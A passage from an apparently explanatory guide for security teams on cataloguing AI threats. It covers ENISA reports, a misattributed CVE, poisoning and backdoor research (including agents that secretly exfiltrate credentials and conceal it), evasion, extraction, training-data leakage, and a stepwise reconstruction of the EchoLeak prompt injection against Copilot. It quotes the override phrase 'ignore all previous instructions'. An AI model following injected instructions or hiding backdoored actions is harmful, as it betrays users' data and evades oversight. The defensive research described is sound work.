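The brief passage on AI as a target covers poisoned models on public hosting sites, malicious instructions in the configuration files of coding assistants (the "Rules File Backdoor"), and "slopsquatting", which exploits software package names that AI invents. It also covers flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot and in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. Boutemeur and colleagues report that attackers used the poisoned models to spread malware. For the other items, they name a technique or a flaw but no victim. The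 executive summary mentions model poisoning among attackers' techniques, but the section on AI describes no case of an attacker corrupting a victim's training data.

### Is misuse of AI more common than attacks on AI?

Boutemeur and colleagues judge from publicly available evidence that people misuse AI tools more often than they try to compromise AI systems. Their footnote cites only one study for this, *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind and two other Google organisations. An assessor could easily read too much into this and rate attacks on AI as unlikely.

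They gathered media reports with a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites, and by searching manually. After removing duplicates and irrelevant items, they had 191 cases from January 2023 to March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, somebody exploited the capabilities of generative AI, for example by cloning a politician's voice. The rest involved attacks on the AI itself, almost all of them demonstrations by researchers. In their table of tactics and goals, tactics against AI systems appear 30 times, 28 of them with research as the goal. The most common of these tactics is prompt injection, which appears 11 times.

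The other two cases came from outside research. Nightshade lets artists invisibly alter their pictures so that models trained on them without permission stop working properly. FreedomGPT is a chatbot without the usual content restrictions. Nightshade is a form of data poisoning, but neither case looks much like an attack on a company's spam filter or customer chatbot.

The study supports ENISA's judgement only weakly, though it is a reasonable source for what it covers. Its data end almost four months before the period of the 2025 edition begins, so it can't show what attackers did then. It also counts many things that a security team would never put in its catalogue, such as fake videos of politicians, which outnumber attacks on language models. The most common goals were to sway public opinion (27 per cent), to make money, often by mass-producing cheap articles and books (21 per cent),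 and to defraud people (18 per cent). Cyberattacks made up 1.2 per cent. A manufacturer can therefore learn very little about its own risks from these figures.

The reliance on media reports skews the comparison further, because someone who fakes a politician's speech wants an audience, while someone who copies a company's model or extracts its training data would rather keep it secret. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on models may be happening without publicity and that the true number of compromises may be higher than two.

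The judgement is still plausible, if only because misusing a chatbot requires only an account, while attacking an AI system requires a worthwhile target and a way to reach it. But it compares two sets of published stories and doesn't give the probability that a particular system will be attacked, so it doesn't give a team grounds for a low rating.

### A flaw in the wrong product

One of the 2025 edition's examples is wrong, and a team can find this out in a few minutes. Boutemeur and colleagues end their section on AI with CVE-2024-27564, an entry in the public register of known vulnerabilities. Citing a blog post by the security company Veriti, they place the flaw in OpenAI's ChatGPT system. The flaw is a server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. These may include internal systems that outsiders can't reach directly.

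The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2024-27564* (2024), names the vendor as "dirk1983", a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, and does not mention OpenAI. The flaw is in pictureproxy.php, a file in software that dirk1983 kept in a repository called "chatgpt". MITRE notes in the record that the repository's name is misleading.

The mistake is easy to understand because an earlier description, preserved in inTheWild's *CVE-2024-27564* (2024), placed the flaw in "ChatGPT commit f9f4bbc" (a commit is a saved version of a program's code). Most readers would take that to mean OpenAI's product, and journalists evidently did. Tenable's *CVE-2024-27564* shows the corrected description beside links to news stories about hackers exploiting a ChatGPT vulnerability, including one about attacks on US government organisations. MITRE last updated its record on 20 March 2025, more than six months before ENISA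 published the 2025 edition, but version 1.2 of that edition still contains the mistake.

Secondary databases are not always reliable either. *CVE-2024-27564* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, has the corrected text and lists the affected product as dirk1983's. But the GitHub advisory in *GHSA-xm2p-hxq8-xj3q* (2024), from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, still has the old wording.

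The flaw is real, and attackers look for it. GCVE's *CVE-2024-27564* lists it as exploited and includes attempts against honeypots, which are decoy systems that record attacks, so a firm that runs dirk1983's code on its web server should deal with it. A team that copied ENISA's sentence into its catalogue would wrongly wait for a patch from OpenAI, or perhaps block ChatGPT, and could overlook the vulnerable file on its own server.

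The example would add little to a catalogue of AI threats even if ENISA had named the right product. Request forgery is an ordinary web flaw that involves no model or training data, and BSI's existing entry on software vulnerabilities covers it.

Before copying any CVE number, a team should open the official record, compare the vendor and product with its own asset list, and note the date of the check. One mistake doesn't discredit the edition's other examples. But ENISA disclaims responsibility for the content of its external sources, so appearing in an EU report doesn't make a claim based on a vendor's blog more reliable.

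### The 2026 edition

ENISA published its next annual report, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026*, on 22 September 2026. According to *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026), the report covers 8,257 incidents from the calendar year 2025. Denial-of-service attacks accounted for 51.3 per cent and unauthorised access for 39.5 per cent. Public administration was again the most affected sector, with 31.8 per cent of incidents. Ideology drove 57.3 per cent of the activity and money 29.3 per cent, while espionage by state-linked groups made up 5.9 per cent.

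The apparent rise of about 70 per cent in attacks between the two editions is unreliable, because both include the first half of 2025 and ENISA has changed how it collects and labels incidents. The percentages translate into roughly 870 intrusions in the older edition and 3,260 cases of unauthorised access in the newer one. A change in what the analysts gathered and what they called it is a more plausible explanation than a near-quadrupling of break-ins. ENISA moved the report into its threat analysis service in January 2025, with a strong focus on data collection, which may explain part of the jump. If the figures for ordinary break-ins can shift this much, a few more reported attacks on AI from one year to the next would be weak evidence that such attacks had increased.

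The new edition again treats AI mainly as a tool for attackers. ENISA (2026) notes in the executive summary that criminals, state-linked groups and those behind information manipulation continued to build AI into their operations. In its press release, ENISA adds that attackers will probably make more use of emerging models. The table of contents lists chapters on sectors, cybercrime, state-linked threats, information manipulation, hacktivism and vulnerabilities, but none on AI as a target. Individual attacks on AI systems may still appear in the chapters on trends or vulnerabilities, so a team should search the text for the names of the AI products it uses.

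The material on suppliers may be the most relevant evidence for AI systems. Pogorelec describes compromised software libraries, code repositories and browser extensions, and a case in Sweden where ransomware at a single IT supplier disrupted the work of about 200 local and regional authorities. None of this is specific to AI, but an organisation that downloads a model from a public repository or buys its chatbot from a small vendor depends on others in the same way. A team could cite the Swedish case under "compromise of components", one of the six threats in ENISA's 2021 report, to show how far damage from one supplier can spread.

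### The November report and its "substantial" rating

In November 2026 ENISA also published its report on the state of cybersecurity in the Union, which appears every two years and covers policy and preparedness as well as threats. It set the threat level at "substantial" (Kitson, 2026, *European cyber security watchdog*). Press coverage concentrated on AI. Euronews' headline, *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026), is typical, and Anadolu Ajansı's *AB Siber Güvenlik Ajansı* reports that AI multiplies the effect of other threats.

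ENISA's "substantial" threat level is unchanged from the previous report and does not yet account for AI. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) explains that ENISA is still evaluating AI's impact before including it in the threat assessment. A team therefore can't copy "substantial" into its AI entries as if ENISA had rated them, or take the unchanged level as a sign that AI has made no difference.

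The report is more useful for reviewing entries that the catalogue already has. In an ENISA survey, 45 per cent of IT service management providers had taken more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, and 43 per cent had carried out no security assessment for a year. According to Zorz, frontier AI will cut the time needed to find a vulnerability from days to hours. ENISA's July paper on frontier AI had already described a worse possibility, which came up in discussions with stakeholders: attackers may have a working exploit before the vendor releases a fix, in which case even prompt patching would be too late.

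These figures justify a higher rating for software vulnerabilities, especially in systems that an outside provider maintains. Such vulnerabilities also affect AI applications, which run on ordinary servers and libraries. The figures don't help an assessor estimate how likely someone is to poison a model's training data or hide instructions in a document that a language model reads.

### What an entry can take from these reports

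The annual reports are good sources for three fields of a catalogue entry: examples that staff will recognise, groups that have shown an interest in AI and what those groups did, and a view of what attackers may do next. Each example needs a reference to the edition and, where possible, to the original source, because the editions overlap and some claims are stronger in a summary than in the footnote.

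ENISA's annual reports can't show how often AI systems are attacked. To calculate a rate, ENISA would need to know how many AI systems organisations in the EU run, how many of them were attacked, and what share of those attacks became public. Suppose an edition contained five cases of poisoned training data. The true number would be about ten if victims noticed and published half of all such attacks, but about five hundred if they noticed and published one in a hundred. The reports don't show which figure is closer, and the same uncertainty applies when an edition contains no cases.

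A team may well find no usable example of a threat such as model extraction in either edition. It should then write "no public case found" in the entry, with the date and the editions it searched. It would need other evidence to call the threat "unlikely".

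## Which attacks on machine-learning models need entries of their own?

About 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model that learns from billions of words of other text. This finding comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a 2025 study by Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and continued with a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise.

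The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The same 250 poisoned documents therefore made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model, but only 0.00016 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter one. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would mean an impractical amount of text. That assumption is no longer a reason for a team to leave data poisoning out of its catalogue.

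### How NIST sorts the attacks

The American standards institute NIST publishes a taxonomy of these attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It sorts them by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. It separates predictive systems, which classify or estimate things, from generative ones, which produce text or images. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can often only use the system as any customer would. Grey-box attacks lie in between.

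Each class of attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning, which a team can copy into an entry's reference field. The table gives only the last three digits.

| Attack | NIST numbers | What the attacker controls | Lifecycle stage | Property harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 012, 013, 024 | Part of the training data | Data ingestion, labelling, training | Integrity or availability |
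| Backdoor | 021, 023 | Part of the training data, often also a later input | The same, with the effect in use | Mainly integrity |
| Model manipulation | 011, 026, 051 | Parameters, training code or model updates | Training, transfer learning, deployment | Integrity or availability |
| Evasion | 022, 025 | The input | In use | Integrity |
| Model extraction | 031 | Queries to the model | In use | Confidentiality |
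| Revealing training data | 032, 033, 034, 038 | Queries, sometimes the model file | In use | Confidentiality |

NIST puts the last two rows under "privacy compromise", but "confidentiality" fits better in a catalogue that follows BSI or ENISA. The taxonomy leaves out accidents and ordinary attacks on IT, so ENISA's 2020 list is still the better source for mislabelled data and similar accidents. In June 2025, NIST reported an error on page x, where the index of attack numbers begins, so a team should check each number against the heading in the main text.

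Energy-latency attacks, which use specially chosen inputs to make a model slow or expensive to run, probably need no separate entry. A team can add them to its denial-of-service entry as an example.

### Data poisoning

Someone who poisons data works with a budget. If D is the genuine training data, the attacker chooses a set P of at most k extra records so that the model trained on both serves the attacker as well as possible:

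maximise A(train(D ∪ P)) over all P with at most k records,

where A scores the finished model from the attacker's point of view. In the spam filter example, D contained 80 "spam" and 20 "not spam" reports about the fraudulent shop. A budget of 60 would have been enough to bring the "spam" share down to half (80 out of 160), so the owner's hundred accounts left 40 to spare.

The share of poisoned records matters here because the false reports compete with genuine ones about the same shop. In the 250-document experiment, the clean text presumably never contained the trigger, so nothing in it contradicted the poison. This may partly explain why extra clean text gave so little protection. Souly and colleagues offer another explanation, that larger models learn from fewer examples.

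Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything, and the damage they do depends on the share of the training data they poison. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures this damage by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. The relative increase in perplexity on clean test text is roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. A defender can usually notice this kind of poisoning because accuracy and other standard measures fall.

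Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because it changes how the model classifies a few chosen inputs, such as one shop's emails, and barely affects overall accuracy. It is easier to spot in the data. A hundred new accounts that each report one message from the same sender would stand out to anyone who checked the filter's logs.

The attacker may need to know very little. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first poisoning attacks, on a generator of computer-worm signatures in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008, assumed that the attacker knew the training method and the data. But the shop owner only has to guess that the filter learns from user reports. An attacker also does not always have to control the labels. In "clean-label" poisoning, the attacker supplies the records and somebody else labels them. For example, a criminal can submit files to a malware database, where antivirus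 software classifies them.

Poisoning has happened outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues describe three cases:

- Users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours in 2016, and Microsoft took it offline.
- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through.
- Somebody submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which led the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family.

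All three systems kept learning from outsiders after release. A team can therefore write "seen in practice" for a system that retrains on what users send, and cite the Gmail case. These cases are much weaker evidence for a model that a company trains once on its own records, since an outsider would first have to gain access to those records.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a form of targeted poisoning that depends on a trigger, such as the T-shirt in ENISA's surveillance camera example. It needs its own entry because the model performs normally until the trigger appears, so there is no drop in accuracy to reveal the attack, as there is with cruder poisoning.

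Gibberish does limited harm, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the 250-document result doesn't prove that so few documents could teach a leading model to leak data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make the finished agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. This could give the attacker control of the user's computer. Developers first pretrain a language model on a vast amount of web text, then train it on smaller, selected data to turn it into an assistant or an agent. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text and kept all later training clean.

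They tried two triggers. One was a file path containing a company's name, which could occur in everyday work at that company. The other was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | Everyday file path | Rare characters |
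|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

The 92.7 per cent figure is for 32 attempts, which makes sense for an attacker who needs only one success among many users, but it is not the risk on a single request. The experiment also used a large amount of poison, roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, the largest agent issued the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run with the rare characters. A team that writes "250 documents are enough" in an entry should therefore add what they were enough for.

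When the victim's own folder names supply an everyday trigger, a backdoor attacker needs to control only the training data. This is an exception to the NIST taxonomy, in which Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the later input, because somebody has to present the trigger. An entry that lists "attacker can influence the input" as a precondition would miss attacks that use everyday triggers.

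The poison must also reach the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined comment sections as a route. They replaced existing comments in stored copies of web pages rather than posting on live sites. Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4 per cent had comments. The planted text survived conversion to plain text on 71.9 per cent of these pages, and 5.5 per cent of the pages where it survived passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 0.13 per cent that any one page could carry planted text into the training data.

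At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into a training set, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. But this comparison favors the attacker, because the simulated comments averaged fewer than 38 words, while the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words). Nobody has shown that 250 short comments have the same effect.

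Later training on clean data may weaken a backdoor, but a team can't rely on it as a control. Souly and colleagues found that continued clean training gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Graf and colleagues used comments to make models favour one company over another, and found that larger models retained less of the bias after clean fine-tuning (further training on a smaller data set). Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the backdoor survived better in larger models. The experiments differ in the planted behaviour, the amount of poisoned data and the later training, so the effect of model size remains unclear.

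Searching a finished model for a hidden trigger works in some cases. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger from the parameters alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, though only in two small models. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters and found no method that reliably exposes every backdoor. Their most successful method tried about 24,000 candidate strings and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, which a defender can't do.

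Other scanners also miss attacks. One approach lets a suspect model write freely so that it might reproduce its poisoned training examples. In a test described in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 such outputs was related to the backdoor. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports that a trigger scanner flagged none of 18 models whose poisoning worked without a trigger. This is another reason to list targeted poisoning and backdoors separately, because a clean trigger scan does not rule out a backdoor and provides no evidence about targeted poisoning.

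The most practical sign of a poisoned model is an action nobody asked for, such as an agent starting to download and run a script. Hughes and colleagues add that a model may have been poisoned if it has become unusually easy to talk out of its safety rules. Vassilev and colleagues list no backdoor among their real poisoning cases, so a team should describe backdoors as "demonstrated in experiments, no public case found".

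### Model manipulation

In what NIST calls model poisoning, an attacker changes the model itself and does not need to insert records into the training data. The attacker may edit the parameters, replace the model file or alter the training code. Vassilev and colleagues describe one attack that interferes with a training program's random choices so that the model does worse on categories the attacker has picked. Checking the training data would not reveal this attack, because the data are genuine.

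In federated learning, several participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their changes to a central server. A dishonest participant can send harmful changes. An attacker usually has to control a large percentage of the participants to ruin the whole model. Inserting a backdoor takes a smaller percentage, but the backdoor tends to fade unless the dishonest participants keep taking part. The server can reject changes that look unusual, though an attacker who knows the filter can design changes that pass it.

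A model's publisher has the most control of all. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that worked correctly until the system date reached 2026. From then on, the agents did what the user asked but also sent the user's login credentials to the attacker. They did so on at least 99.6 per cent of the triggered requests, and in the main test they never mentioned it in their replies. On 18 standard benchmarks, the poisoned versions of the larger model scored about as well on average as the original, so a buyer comparing benchmark scores would have no reason to reject them.

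Pallakonda and colleagues also varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data in 161 training runs. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports much lower thresholds for adapters, small add-on files that change a model's behaviour. The threshold was 23 poisoned examples for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 15 for one with 7 billion, though the figure of 15 rests on only three training runs. Pallakonda and colleagues agree with Souly and colleagues that a large volume of clean data offers little protection. But the thresholds in these fine-tuning experiments range from 15 examples to at least 750, depending on the method and the planted behaviour, so an entry should not give any single number as a safe limit.

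Because these attacks also use poisoned training data, the most useful way to classify them is by who controls the training. If an outsider slips records into the organisation's own data, the entry is data poisoning, and the remedy is to check the data. If a supplier delivers a model that is already corrupt, the entry is model manipulation, and the organisation has to check the supplier and limit what the model is allowed to do.

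The visible sign also depends on the attacker. A file that somebody swapped on the way will have a different checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, from the one the publisher lists. If the publisher is the attacker, the checksums will match, but the organisation can still watch what the agent does. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that inspects each action before the agent carries it out. In their test, it caught every theft of credentials and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate actions. But every malicious action was the same command, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would catch a different one.

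ENISA's 2025 annual report says that criminals have used poisoned models on public hosting sites to spread malware. A team can cite this as a real case of malicious model files. The entry should distinguish it from attacks that secretly change a model's answers or decisions, for which the evidence above comes from experiments.

### Evasion

Evasion leaves the model as it is and changes what the model sees. If x is an input, y the correct answer and f the model, the attacker looks for a small change δ that makes the output as wrong as possible:

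maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ no larger than ε,

where L, the loss, measures how wrong the answer is and ε limits the size of the change. The limit keeps the input recognisable, so that a person still sees a stop sign while the model sees something else.

Small changes to a model's input can have a large effect on its output because they add up. Suppose a detector takes in 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It adds the brightness of half of them, subtracts that of the other half, and raises an alarm if the total is above zero. For one picture, the total is 60. An attacker darkens every pixel in the first half by 0.01 and brightens every pixel in the second half by the same amount. Nobody would notice, but the 10,000 changes together lower the total by 100, to minus 40, so the detector raises no alarm. Real models are more complicated, but they also combine many small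 contributions.

Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea of altering inputs to fool a model back to 1988. By 2004 researchers had shown how to fool simple spam filters, and in 2013 two teams independently found an efficient way to calculate the changes needed to fool neural networks. Later, researchers fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.

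These calculations are easiest with full knowledge of the model, but keeping the model secret is weak protection. An attacker who sees only the model's answers can often find a working change with fewer than 1,000 queries, though the logs may then show many almost identical inputs from one source. An attacker can also build a similar model, find an input that fools it and use that input on the real target, which may leave no sign in the logs.

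Defences have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study in which attacks evaded 10 methods of detecting altered inputs and another in which they defeated 13 defences. They regard three approaches as resilient: training on altered inputs with the correct labels, taking the model's most common result across many noisy copies of an input, and proving mathematically that small changes cannot alter the result. The first two can reduce accuracy, and the third works only for some kinds and sizes of model, so an entry can recommend all three only as partial controls.

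Evasion is well documented outside the laboratory, though real attackers use cruder methods than researchers do. ID.me, a face recognition service that American states used to check benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, though this figure does not show how many succeeded. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or presented pictures or videos of somebody else. According to US prosecutors, a man from New Jersey later used wigs to get false driving licences past ID.me in a $2.5 million fraud.

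A study of a commercial detector for phishing websites supports the same conclusion. Researchers found 100 attempts at evasion among 4,600 uncertain cases that the detector had passed to human analysts. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the mathematical methods from the research literature. This is probably an undercount, because a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been among the uncertain cases.

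A team can describe evasion attacks on face recognition and phishing detection as "seen repeatedly in practice". The entry should cover visible changes, such as wigs and blurred logos, as well as invisible ones. ENISA's 2021 definition of evasion refers to small changes to an input that cause a large error, which would lead an assessor to overlook somebody in a mask. Prompt injection needs a separate entry because it works through instructions that a language model follows.

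### Model extraction

In model extraction, an attacker learns how a model works by sending it queries and studying the results. A hypothetical website values used cars at 20,000 euros, minus 1,500 euros for each year of age and 5 cents for each kilometre. A competitor enters a new car with no kilometres and gets 20,000 euros. The same car gets 18,500 euros if it is one year old, and 19,500 euros if it is new but has 10,000 kilometres. From these three results, the competitor can work out all three numbers in the formula, even though any customer might make the same queries.

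Large models have far too many parameters for this to work as neatly. Vassilev and colleagues report that an exact copy is impossible in general, and that even a guaranteed functional equivalent can take an impractical amount of computation. Attackers therefore usually settle for an imitation that performs about as well on the task. Some recover part of the model mathematically, some train a copy on the model's answers, and some measure physical traces such as electromagnetic signals from the computer running it. The first two methods require only permission to query the model, but the third requires access on or near the machine.

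Model extraction immediately harms confidentiality, but attackers may also use the copy to practise evasion. Researchers trained an imitation of Proofpoint's email protection system, studied it, and used what they learned to get past the real product. An assessor who rates extraction only by the model's commercial value would overlook this risk.

A defender may detect extraction when one customer sends unusually many queries, or queries that cover the possible inputs too evenly for normal use. Query limits make extraction slower and more expensive. ENISA's control against oracle attacks, returning only the answer, also helps. Determined attackers can get around these measures, for instance by spreading their queries over several accounts.

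Model extraction works against commercial services. Researchers copied simple models from several online services, and others later recovered one layer of commercial language models and previously unknown details of their size. Vassilev and colleagues name no criminal or competitor who has done the same, but their report is a taxonomy, not a survey of incidents. Until a search of newer sources finds a named case, a team can describe extraction as "demonstrated by researchers against live services", but not as "theoretical".

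### Attacks that reveal training data

A trained model can reveal information about the records it learned from. In membership inference, the attacker already has somebody's record and tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If the model was trained on the records of patients with a rare disease, confirming that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

The simplest method exploits models' usual tendency to do better on their training examples. The attacker measures the model's loss on a record and guesses "member" if it is below a threshold. Researchers often measure success as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. If the attacker tests 100 members and 100 outsiders and guesses "member" for 60 of the first group and 40 of the second, the result is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Guessing at random gives 0 on average, and a perfect attack gives 1.

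This measure can hide serious harm. Another attacker might identify only 5 of the 100 members but wrongly flag no one, which gives a score of 0.05. For those five patients, this attack is worse than the first one, because the attacker can be confident about each of them. A team testing its own model should therefore also measure how many members an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging almost no one.

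Attackers can also try to recover the training data itself. Model inversion produces a typical example of a category, such as a face that resembles the training photos of one person, but not an actual photo. Reconstruction recovers individual records, which researchers have done for some small neural networks when they had the parameters. Property inference reveals a fact about the whole data set, such as the share of customers with a certain characteristic, which a company may want to keep from competitors.

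Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training text word for word. Vassilev and colleagues report that some models revealed email addresses in more than 8 per cent of attempts, though they sometimes assigned an address to the wrong person. Researchers also recovered parts of *New York Times* articles by entering one sentence and letting the model continue. Models tend to reveal more when the attacker already knows more, and larger models are more likely to reproduce text exactly.

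Most of these attacks require only querying the model and reading its answers, and a single query rarely looks suspicious. Defenders can check for weaknesses in advance by comparing the model's performance on its training data and on new data. If it performs much better on the training data, membership inference is likely to work. Developers can also add invented records, called canaries, to the training data and check whether the model reproduces them. If it does, it has memorised individual records and may leak real ones too.

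Differential privacy, a widely used defence and one of the controls in ENISA's 2021 report, limits what a model can reveal about any individual. Smaller values of its parameter ε (unrelated to the ε in the formula for evasion) give stronger protection. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 data. The guarantee at that value is weak, because it allows a given result to be over 300 million times as likely with a person's record as without it. Real protection is often better than this worst case, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend testing it with simulated attacks. Differential privacy does nothing against model extraction, and several studies found that it failed to stop property inference.

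A leak of personal data is a legal problem as well as a loss of confidentiality. ENISA pointed out in 2020 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation makes security a precondition for processing personal data, so processing it without appropriate measures is unlawful. That is a good reason to list attacks that leak personal data separately from model extraction, even though both begin with queries. Model extraction exposes the organisation's own property, while these attacks expose people who may not know that their records were used.

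The evidence is much the same as for extraction. Researchers have recovered real training text from language models, but Vassilev and colleagues describe no malicious case. A victim might never find out, since the only trace is a list of ordinary-looking questions. A team should mark the entry "demonstrated by researchers". It should also name the data set at risk, because a model trained on public weather records needs far less protection than one trained on patient files.

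## Which threats do language models and agents add?

To cover language models and agents, a threat catalogue needs six entries that ENISA's 2020 list lacks or covers only in part: prompt injection, poisoned memory or documents, misuse of an agent's tools, disclosure through outputs, compromise of the AI supply chain, and harmful actions that no attacker caused. Most of these threats arise because language models take instructions in ordinary language and can't reliably tell them from text they are only supposed to read.

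### Direct and indirect prompt injection

A language model's prompt is the text it receives. In a company's chatbot, the prompt usually contains the operator's standing instructions, the user's question and any documents the software has fetched to help answer it. In prompt injection, an attacker gets instructions into the prompt so that the model follows them against the wishes of its operator or user.

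In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer might tell a shop's chatbot to forget its rules and grant a discount. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) cites two aims that researchers identified in 2022: to make the model do the attacker's task instead of its own, and to make it reveal its hidden instructions.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker can target a chatbot without using it, by placing instructions in a web page, an email or a shared document that the model later reads for someone else. Researchers demonstrated this in 2023 with hidden text on a web page that made a chatbot override its rules.

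One catalogue entry can cover both forms, but it should list their preconditions separately. A firm that lets only employees use its chatbot has prevented most direct attacks, but any outsider who can email an employee may still be able to attack indirectly. The possible damage also differs, because an indirect attacker acts with the victim's access to files and tools.

### Why the usual cure is not available

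Programmers know how to fix the search box in the payroll example, which passed whatever a visitor typed straight to the database. They have the program send the database a fixed command, such as "find the employee with this name", and send the visitor's text separately as a value. If the visitor types a command, the database searches for an employee with that text as a name and finds none.

A language model doesn't receive data separately from instructions. The software joins the operator's instructions, the user's question and the fetched email into one sequence of text, and the model predicts a continuation from all of it. Reddy and Gujral point out that developers can't check free-form language against a fixed format, as they could with a date or a postcode. The content alone doesn't show whether a text is an attack either, since "Please send the project figures to the auditor by Friday"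 is a proper instruction to the person who receives the email but could also be an attack on the assistant that reads it.

Developers can put markers around text from outside sources and tell the model never to obey anything between them. The model will probably comply, but the markers and the warning are also text, so there is no guarantee that it always will. Filters can catch typical phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", but attackers can use other words.

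The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common security risks, therefore advises developers to assume that the model's instructions will eventually fail. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP wants them to limit what the model may do and where its outputs can go. The controls field of an entry should start with those limits and describe filters as partial protection.

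### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and the company files that the employee can open. In January 2025 researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this information by sending one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack in four steps:

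1. The attacker writes an email that looks like an ordinary business request to a human reader, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions lets it through. It asks for confidential project material and adds that the answer should not mention the email.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question. Copilot fetches the email together with internal files and follows its instructions by writing confidential details into a web address in the answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but it missed links written in a less common notation.
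3. The address is supposed to be that of an image. The employee's software tries to load the image as soon as the answer appears, so nobody has to click.
4. A browser rule blocks images from unknown sites. The attacker therefore routes the request through a Microsoft Teams preview service, which is on the approved list. The service fetches the address and delivers the confidential details to the attacker's server.

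For the attack to work, the email had to arrive and Copilot had to retrieve it when the employee asked for something sensitive. The attacker needed no account or malware, and the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately, Microsoft repaired its servers in May 2025, and both companies disclosed it on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the American cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded exploitation as "none" on 14 June. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is fair in that it worked against a product in daily use. A catalogue should describe it as "demonstrated against a live product, no known victim".

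The public record for CVE-2025-32711 describes the flaw as "AI command injection" in a hosted service. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the American National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the higher score and a different weakness type from GCVE's copy. A team that copies a score into an entry should note who assigned it.

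Microsoft has fixed this vulnerability, and customers didn't have to install anything. The underlying weakness remains, and researchers have found it in other assistants and in earlier versions of this one. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which an email made the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, using characters the user couldn't see. That attack still required a click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, six months before Aim Security found an attack that didn't require one.

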